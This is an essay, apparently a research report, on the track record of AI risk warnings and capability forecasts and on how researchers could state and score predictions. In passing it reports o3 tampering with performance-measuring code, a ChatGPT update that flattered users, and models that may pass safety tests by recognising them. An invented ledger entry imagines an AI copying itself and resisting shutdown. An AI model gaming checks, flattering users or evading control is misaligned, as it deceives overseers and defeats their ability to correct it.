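In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It published only a small version, "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed fake news, impersonation and spam as examples. Journalists described the model as "too dangerous to release", though OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and given no probability of harm. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

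No wave of misuse followed the full release of GPT-2 either, so the delay can't have prevented one. The warning was a false alarm for that model, although OpenAI had only said that misuse was possible. The delay did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model that few people could have used for much. People later used stronger models to produce spam and fake articles in bulk, so OpenAI identified the right kind of harm but warned of it too early.

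The claims about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 model, were easier to check than those about GPT-2. Anthropic's security testers reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. A program's maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real, but nobody could have confirmed in 2019 that GPT-2 would flood the internet with propaganda.

### Warnings about behaviour

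Researchers have done best when they predicted how models would misbehave. In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues warned in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that a system might find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in some of its tests, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. That April OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

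These successes don't confirm the larger warning. A model that cheats on a programming test shows that training can produce behaviour its developers didn't want, which is one step in the argument for catastrophe. The later steps require much more capable systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

### Scored forecasts of capabilities

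Forecasts of AI capabilities have the best records, because many had deadlines and some forecasters answered the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war and other risks, and others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

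The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that language models did much better than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress most. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that score in July 2025.

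Forecasters in the same tournament also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Grading the forecasts about test scores can't settle that disagreement, because a person can underestimate how fast AI's scores will rise and still be right that humans will keep control.

The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own answers and other people's with what had happened by October 2026.

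| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
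| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose which questions to discuss, so the table may exaggerate the pattern. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated what the models could do and how much companies would earn, but not how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

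The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027. He had thought having a new idea would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

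The heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent predictions, five of which had resolved by August 2026. Only the Olympiad medal prediction came true. The misses included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but Todd also finds company leaders slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

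Another forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the likelihood at only about 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research and builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, during 2027. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of executives and officials stays in charge.

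Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar story in 2021 about the years to 2026. In it he predicted models that reason step by step and American export controls on AI chips. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) called the story "frighteningly accurate", though it overestimated AI propaganda. This record was one reason people took the new scenario seriously.

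The five forecasters called the scenario their "best guess" but also "one of many possible futures". Their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. They define AGI as AI better than top experts at nearly everything. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, were later. The mode and median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the median is in 2029, and there is a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

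Scott Alexander, who wrote *AI 2027* with four others, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published the same day, that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was only about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

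Readers of the scenario itself could easily miss this. Its title was a year, and its text described the jump from automated engineers to superhuman AI over the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase seems to have referred to the speed of the jump, but a reader could reasonably have applied it to the date. A note about modes and medians appeared on the website in November 2025, seven months after publication. When a critic argued in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the dates were too early, one of the forecasters replied that they all also expected things to take until after 2027.

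### The postponed apocalypse

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". At the turn of the year his group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that gave later dates than the old one. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc. reported that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, which doesn't happen even in the scenario's worse ending. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

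AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that several newspapers had made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the mode of the old forecast with an output of the new model. It said some had also mistaken Eli Lifland's settings, the website's default, for Kokotajlo's. The group conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently, and it listed both men's median dates for AGI as far back as it could find them.

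| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers correctly reported that both men had pushed their dates back by two to four years, but almost nobody mentioned that they had earlier brought those dates forward by decades.

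### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first months with events. They estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The February estimate averaged over categories, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% then too. The 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The figure was only about 17% for how much AI was speeding up AI research, on which the scenario's whole plot depends.

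An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's writers has kept a separate record of the scenario's predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, sorts 53 of them by status.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker counts the first three groups as successes, which is 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that are still emerging or untestable would raise this to 27 of 31, or 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions as successes would lower it to 26%. AI agents gather the evidence, and the consultant approves each change of status. These decisions are based partly on comparisons with the scenario writers' own grades, so the tracker isn't a fully independent check.

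It found that dangers have arrived earlier than the abilities that were supposed to cause them. The scenario predicted that a model would score 85% on a programming test called SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that a model as good at hacking as Mythos would not arrive until early 2027, about a year after Anthropic announced one. Slower progress on the benchmark did not mean that the security warnings could wait.

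A shorter scorecard of another well-known forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, gives a similar impression. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fall far behind.

### The dates move back

The AI Futures Project began moving its dates earlier again within months of the headlines. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

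In November METR published an estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, based on unusual access to the company. METR put it at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that the company had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

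In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AGI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them again has a median AGI forecast in 2027.

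Newspapers had mocked these forecasters for alarmism, but their forecast turned out to be far too cautious. Their new forecast could be an overreaction. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times and AI's share of it is the same, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which would have surprised them much less. They describe their explanation of the error as highly preliminary.

Frequent revisions can be reasonable, but if a forecaster's dates always moved later, readers could predict the next delay, and the forecaster should already have included it. These dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one would expect from people responding to evidence. The size of the swing, though, suggests that the August model understated the uncertainty.

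### The charge of crying wolf

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many people found it disappointing. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his reasons. Sacks wrote that the "doomers" had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were in fact close together and kept overtaking each other.

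Sacks had a point about competition, because *AI 2027* depicted OpenBrain as three to nine months ahead of its rivals. But the rapid takeoff in that scenario was still two years away, so August 2025 was too early to declare it wrong. Sacks partly allowed for this himself, saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

When Kokotajlo's dates slipped, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy. He had earlier called such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the belief that AGI is near attracts investment. If he is right, the warnings helped to speed up what they warned about, which is more serious than getting a date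 wrong. His charge is hard to test, though, because the companies were also predicting AGI themselves and had fast-growing revenue to show investors.

The usual reply to the charge of crying wolf is that nobody serious had promised AGI in 2027. The AI Futures Project says it was never confident of any particular year, and its published medians support this. The reply is weaker for people who give a probability of doom but no date, because they avoid the charge only by making a claim that nobody can check.

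Critics have also made forecasts. Marcus wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", a clear forecast that should be graded when the term ends in January 2029. According to Todd, Marcus also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", but it turned out to be one of the few that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics.

### What the errors have cost

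The evidence that forecast errors have harmed AI safety researchers is thin and consists mostly of remarks by a few officials and their critics. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the White House policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, who after GPT-5 called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Marcus reports that Krishnan was angry again when Kokotajlo changed his forecast dates. The LessWrong post *GPT-5* described Washington as quickly deciding that AGI was no longer a worry. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that people like Sacks would get a false sense of security, even though the model's performance had stayed on the existing trend.

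These remarks show that officials used the apparent failures in argument, but not that the failures changed anyone's policy. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, before the release of *AI 2027* and the disappointment over GPT-5. By that November, Sacks was attacking the warners' funding and motives. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) covered his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning people against AI. Better forecasts probably won't win over an official who objects to a warning's funders.

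Vice President JD Vance knew about *AI 2027*. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the United States might have to pause AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause and could then end up in control. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes this answer and concludes that the scenario had failed to persuade him. But Vance objected to the proposed pause and didn't dispute the scenario's dates.

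Surveys don't show much either. In Pew polls, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. This is weak evidence that the public still believes warnings, because people may be worried about jobs or fake videos, and the question doesn't measure trust in AI safety researchers. A better test would be to ask the same people about their trust in those researchers before and after a prominent forecast failed.

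There is also no good evidence of lost funding. Sacks complained that the movement had too much money. Anthropic gave METR deep access to its research in 2026, so at least one major company still thought an outside evaluator was worth listening to. The errors may have done harm that nobody has measured, such as leading officials to quietly stop taking meetings.

### A warning with its methods withheld

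On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint warning that outsiders could not check (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but they did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

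The warning had reached the public in pieces. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had advised an immediate move to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which the weaknesses don't affect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, after which the government and the companies tried to calm people down. The joint statement said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies still recommended a faster switch (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and other laboratories may find the same weaknesses.

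When the evidence is secret, outsiders have to judge a warning by its source, as Europeans who remembered Iraq did when American agencies warned them about Ukraine. AI companies are awkward sources because a frightening discovery also advertises the model that made it. But The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both companies also moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which would be a needless expense if the danger weren't real.

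This confirmation covers only the weaknesses, not the harm they might lead to. The companies gave neither a probability nor a date for criminals or governments exploiting the flaws. If everyone replaces the old encryption in time, there may never be an attack, and some people will say, as they did after Y2K, that there was nothing to fix. The companies could then publish the withheld methods, and anyone could try them on a system that still used the old encryption.

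## How AI safety researchers should state and track predictions

Anthropic and OpenAI warned that some of the internet's cryptography is weak, but gave no probability or date for an attack, so whatever happens, it will be hard to judge whether the warning was too strong or too mild. AI safety researchers can avoid this problem with a few habits, most of which correct mistakes people made when warning of famines, pandemics or conflicts. The evidence is good for some of these habits, but for others it comes from one or two cases.

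### Event, date and probability

A forecast should give a date, a probability, and an event that an outsider could recognise. In 2009, British officials could lower their planning figure for swine flu deaths as the evidence improved. The 1976 warning described a pandemic only as "possible", a word too vague for new evidence to change.

The best evidence for stating forecasts as numbers comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics, as if the forecasters had used words instead.

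- Rounding to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", increased the average error by 31%.
- Rounding to three, such as low, medium and high confidence, increased it by 12%.
- Rounding to seven increased it by only 1–2%, though the very best forecasters lost more.

A rough number keeps most of the value of an exact one. The forecasts looked 76 days ahead on average, so they are strong evidence for putting numbers on predictions about next quarter, but much weaker evidence for doing so with predictions about 2040.

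Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good.

Some AI researchers already state their predictions as probabilities. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, posted predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research, meaning that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. She gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. Her definition of the first event is exact, but no company will actually fire all its technical staff to test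 it, so somebody will have to estimate whether it has been met.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to grade probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1.

| Forecasts | Square for each event that happened (2) | Square for each that didn't (8) | Brier score |
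|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0% every time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% every time | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 60% for the two that happened, 10% for the rest | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The forecaster who always said 20% was well calibrated and scored better than the one who ruled everything out. But a constant 20% doesn't show which two events to prepare for. The forecaster in the last row scored much better by distinguishing those two events from the rest.

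The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", or saying something other than what they believed to get a better grade. Imagine a researcher who believes the chance of an event is 30% but says 10% to avoid looking alarmist. If 30% is right, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. If she had said 30%, it would have been 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The expected penalty for shading a forecast is always the square of the amount shaded, here 0.2² = 0.04. (Brier's original formula also counted the error on "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones.)

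Brier also compared probabilities with outcomes. In one series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more. Forecasters who see this kind of comparison can correct their overconfidence, and training seems to help too. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that training in probability and working in teams each made forecasts more accurate.

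The Brier score is easy to apply to AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey of 421 people who estimated, among other things, the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Three questions about one company are far too few to show that these forecasters lacked skill, but they did underestimate the danger from weapons.

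### Yearly and cumulative risk

If the risk of a catastrophe is 5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the risk over the decade is about 40%. A risk of 5% for the whole decade is only about 0.5% a year. A journalist who leaves out "a year" or "by 2036" can mislead readers by a factor of eight or ten.

Cotra's 0.5% for loss of control covers about one year, while the 3% chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covers the period to 2100. If that one-year risk stayed the same every year from 2027 to 2100, it would add up to about 31%. The two figures can't be converted into each other, because loss of control need not mean extinction and the risk would probably not stay constant. Still, anyone who compared them in a table without dates would rank them in the wrong order.

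A cumulative forecast should also fall as its deadline approaches. Someone who expects a 5% risk each year starts with 40% for the decade, and after five years without the event should give 23% for the remaining five. The forecaster's view of the yearly risk hasn't changed, though critics may call the lower figure backing down. Giving cumulative figures for several dates, such as 2028, 2031 and 2036, shows the yearly risk and lets it vary over time.

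### Conditions, precautions and triggers

Researchers should say whether a forecast assumes that nobody responds to it, as the CDC's 2014 Ebola projection did. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urged companies to pause or slow down. If companies do so, that assumption won't hold, and the forecast can't be fairly tested.

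Publishing both a conditional and an overall probability is safer. For example, a researcher might give a milestone a 60% chance if nobody slows down. If they also expect a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent the milestone, their overall probability is 45%. The overall figure can be scored whether or not a slowdown happens. The conditional figure needs a rule, written beforehand, for what counts as a slowdown, because otherwise researchers could excuse almost any miss. The Ebola case shows why conditions matter, but also that people may repeat a forecast without its stated condition.

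Researchers should also distinguish what is likely from what is worth acting on. Under the cost-loss rule, an inexpensive precaution can make sense against something that probably won't happen. Cotra handled this well by writing that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026, but that the world was unprepared for the small chance that something would. The road-salting experiments support giving people both a probability and a recommendation, and adding a comparison when the probability is low. AI researchers have no usual rate to compare with, so they would have to use last year's estimate or another familiar risk.

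It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would change the plan, which the CDC failed to do in 1976. An AI company could commit to withdrawing a model if it breaks out of a test environment, and a researcher could say what evidence would make her halve her estimate of the danger. The evidence for this approach is mixed: a trigger agreed in advance seems to have worked well for flood aid in Bangladesh, but the European vaccine contracts of 2009 show that a badly chosen trigger can be expensive.

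### Misses, revisions and judges

Lifland and Kokotajlo have been unusually open about errors in their *AI 2027* forecasts. They disclosed that a graph published with the scenario was wrong. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected one. Whether AI appeared to be ahead of schedule therefore depended on which graph a reader used.

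A revised forecast is most useful when it includes the old number and the reason for the new one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a researcher raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He warned that his guesses were unstable, so readers shouldn't make much of the difference between 27% and 30%.

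There is little evidence that admitting misses preserves trust. Explaining false alarms seems to help maintain trust in emergency alerts, but nobody seems to have tested this on experts who publish their forecasting records. The better argument for tracking misses is that forecasters can't correct a bias they haven't measured.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has one of the longest public records of predictions. By 2026 it had graded 69 of its yearly predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It never edits the original wording, and it publishes a reason for every grade. But it doesn't attach probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 33 hits is more or fewer than should have been expected. The report also found that many misses were right about the direction and wrong about the date. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian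 chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, and chips were at the centre of export controls by 2022. Probabilities for several dates would have shown that these predictions were early rather than simply mistaken.

Of the ten predictions they made in 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so their success rate was 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 45% if each counts as half. They grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

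Cotra ran into the same difficulty when she graded her 2026 forecasts early, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had thought it about 20% likely that AI could write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. By August AI had found many new proofs, but some readers doubted that it could write them up on its own. Cotra called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". If the event counts as having happened, her 20% scores 0.64, and if not, 0.04. (She had two AI models help with the grading, and they disagreed about whether an AI could already organise a child's birthday party.)

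An outside judge would at least have no stake in the answer. The advice to use one has firmer support than most, because the IPC's Famine Review Committee has worked this way since 2014 and has overruled both national analysts and FEWS NET. But an outside judge can't fix a badly written question. The survey that Epoch AI describes also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the organisers had to void that question because OpenAI dropped the category.

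### A sample ledger entry

The independent *AI 2027 Tracker* gives each prediction its own page, with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, and what would change its status. A ledger of probabilities could use a similar format. The entry below is entirely invented and shows how a page might look in spring 2028.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | During 2027, an AI system will run for at least 30 days outside the control of any person or organisation, despite attempts to stop it. |
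| Resolution rule | Yes if two of three named outside judges agree by 31 March 2028. Copies that someone runs on purpose don't count. If the judges can't get enough evidence, the entry stays in the ledger as "unresolved". |
| Probability | 2% for the whole of 2027. |
| Condition | No government or group of companies halts the training of leading models for more than three months. If one does, the entry is void. Overall probability, halt or no halt: 1.8%. |
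| Recommended action | Every leading company should rehearse an emergency shutdown, which is worth the cost at any probability above 0.1%. |
| Earlier indicators | A: by 30 June, a company confirms that a model copied itself to an outside computer without permission (30%). B: by 30 September, outside testers find that a leading model can keep control of a server while its owners try to remove it (40%). C: by 31 December, an AI-led attack steals a leading company's model (10%). |
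| Revision history | 1 January: 2%. 1 July: 3% for the rest of the year, because A happened. 1 October: 1% for the rest of the year, because B didn't happen and only three months were left. |
| Result | No, by unanimous decision. Brier score of the first forecast: 0.0004. A happened, B and C didn't. Brier score of the indicators: 0.22. |

The near-perfect score of 0.0004 is almost no evidence of skill, because a forecast of 0% would have scored 0 and a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. The indicators are a much better test of whether this person understands AI, and on those the forecaster did only slightly better than someone who said 50% each time.

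State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a real prediction much like indicator C, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a complete closed model.

### Scoring something that can happen only once

A catastrophe such as human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left to grade the forecast. Researchers can still test the beliefs behind the forecast by predicting indicators, which are related events that come sooner and more often. Indicators work best when people who disagree about the catastrophe also disagree about the indicator. One tournament question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he says so, the odds should shift ninefold towards the experts' view, and otherwise they should shift towards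 the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09. If both groups had given 5%, the outcome would not help us decide which of them to believe.

A weakness of this method is that skill at forecasting indicators may not carry over to forecasting the catastrophe itself. In the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the scores gave little reason to trust the worried forecasters more than the calm ones, or the reverse. Famine forecasters have a milder version of this problem, since FEWS NET's projections are much less accurate for famine than overall.

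Indicators can also be poor predictors of catastrophe because of how researchers choose them. By August 2026 AI was reaching Cotra's milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, but she didn't automatically raise her estimates for the extreme outcomes, because she had picked tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A model might also behave well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests, so the indicators would show no problem even as the danger grew. Or an alarming indicator might lead companies to fix the problem and so prevent the catastrophe.

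Researchers can reduce these problems by using several kinds of indicator, including some that depend on events outside the laboratory, and by writing down beforehand how much each should change their estimate. The method still can't show that a 2% forecast should have been 0.2%.

### Numbers that people ignore or misquote

Even a carefully stated probability may be ignored, or repeated without its date and condition, as happened with the Ebola projection and the medians behind *AI 2027*. People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, a probability many people would find terrifying.

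Verbal forecasts are no safer than numerical ones, as the Bay of Pigs shows. A forecaster can put the probability, date and main condition in one sentence, which makes them harder to quote separately, and can avoid a headline that contradicts the text. *AI 2027* would probably have caused less confusion if it had been named after a forecaster's median year. These steps won't stop a hostile reader from misrepresenting a forecast, but a dated public record makes it easier to show what the forecaster wrote.

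### False precision

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more serious objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). They argue that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has comparable data or theory for extinction by AI. A figure such as 10% is therefore a guess that looks like a measurement, and governments owe people a better reason for restricting what they do.

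A good track record can't settle whether a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster might overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a trillion forecasts before the other could be confident of getting a better Brier score.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let the public see who has been consistently accurate about AI progress. That is a good defence of forecasts about progress, but the tournament results suggest that accuracy on those is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction. Friedman and colleagues' result doesn't support long-range estimates either, because their forecasts covered only months ahead.

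Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat an extinction estimate as a measurement, but leaving out the number doesn't remove the guess. An official who hears "a serious risk" still has to decide whether it justifies spending a billion dollars, and will do so using a private estimate that nobody else can examine. It seems better for researchers to publish a round figure or a wide range, explain their reasoning, and say which decisions depend on the estimate. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 10% can agree on a precaution that is worth taking at anything above 0.1%. But a guess is a poor basis for a ban that makes sense only above 5%, because that decision depends heavily on the quality of the estimate.

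Narayanan and Kapoor also think forecasts of milestones can be useful, provided the questions are relevant. Their cautionary example is a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, but the detailed criteria defined matching human intelligence as doing well in graduate exams. That gave the question a clear answer, but one that would be little help in judging whether AI could replace workers, let alone threaten anyone.

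### The temptation to understate

Researchers who expect ridicule for a false alarm may publish lower numbers than they believe. IPC analysts seem to have done something similar, since they placed suspiciously many areas just below the crisis threshold. AI forecasters have also underestimated progress several times, but this doesn't show that fear lowered their forecasts, because people who reported what they believed were surprised too. No study seems to have separated fear of ridicule from honest error.

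The Brier score does little to discourage forecasters from understating small risks. Someone who believes 3% but says 1% worsens their expected score by only 0.0004, far too little to outweigh the prospect of a mocking headline. Anonymous forecasts would help, because researchers could compare them with the same group's public forecasts. Forecasters should also track how often events turn out worse or faster than they expected, as carefully as critics count false alarms.

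### Warnings from companies that build AI

AI companies can benefit both from frightening forecasts, which can advertise their products, and from reassuring ones, which can keep regulators away. These motives are a reason to check the companies' claims more carefully, but they don't make the claims false. A company can help by stating its forecast precisely enough to check. Redwood Research had to supply its own definition before it could grade Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, and wished Anthropic had also predicted some earlier steps.

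A company should not be the only judge of its own warnings. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the questions about danger depended on OpenAI's ratings of itself, and many forecasters suspected that it would be reluctant to raise them. Companies could register forecasts with an outside body before launching a model, and show secret evidence to testers who are free to disagree in public. Forecasters already seem to rely more on outside evidence. When Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward, their most important source was METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. They also used Anthropic's self-reported figures, but warned that these might be too optimistic.

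Outside evaluators need protection from pressure as well as access. An evaluator that depends on one AI company for money or data could face the kind of pressure that FEWS NET faced over its Gaza alert. FEWS NET is a single case, but having several funders and keeping findings public during a dispute would reduce the risk for AI evaluators too.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

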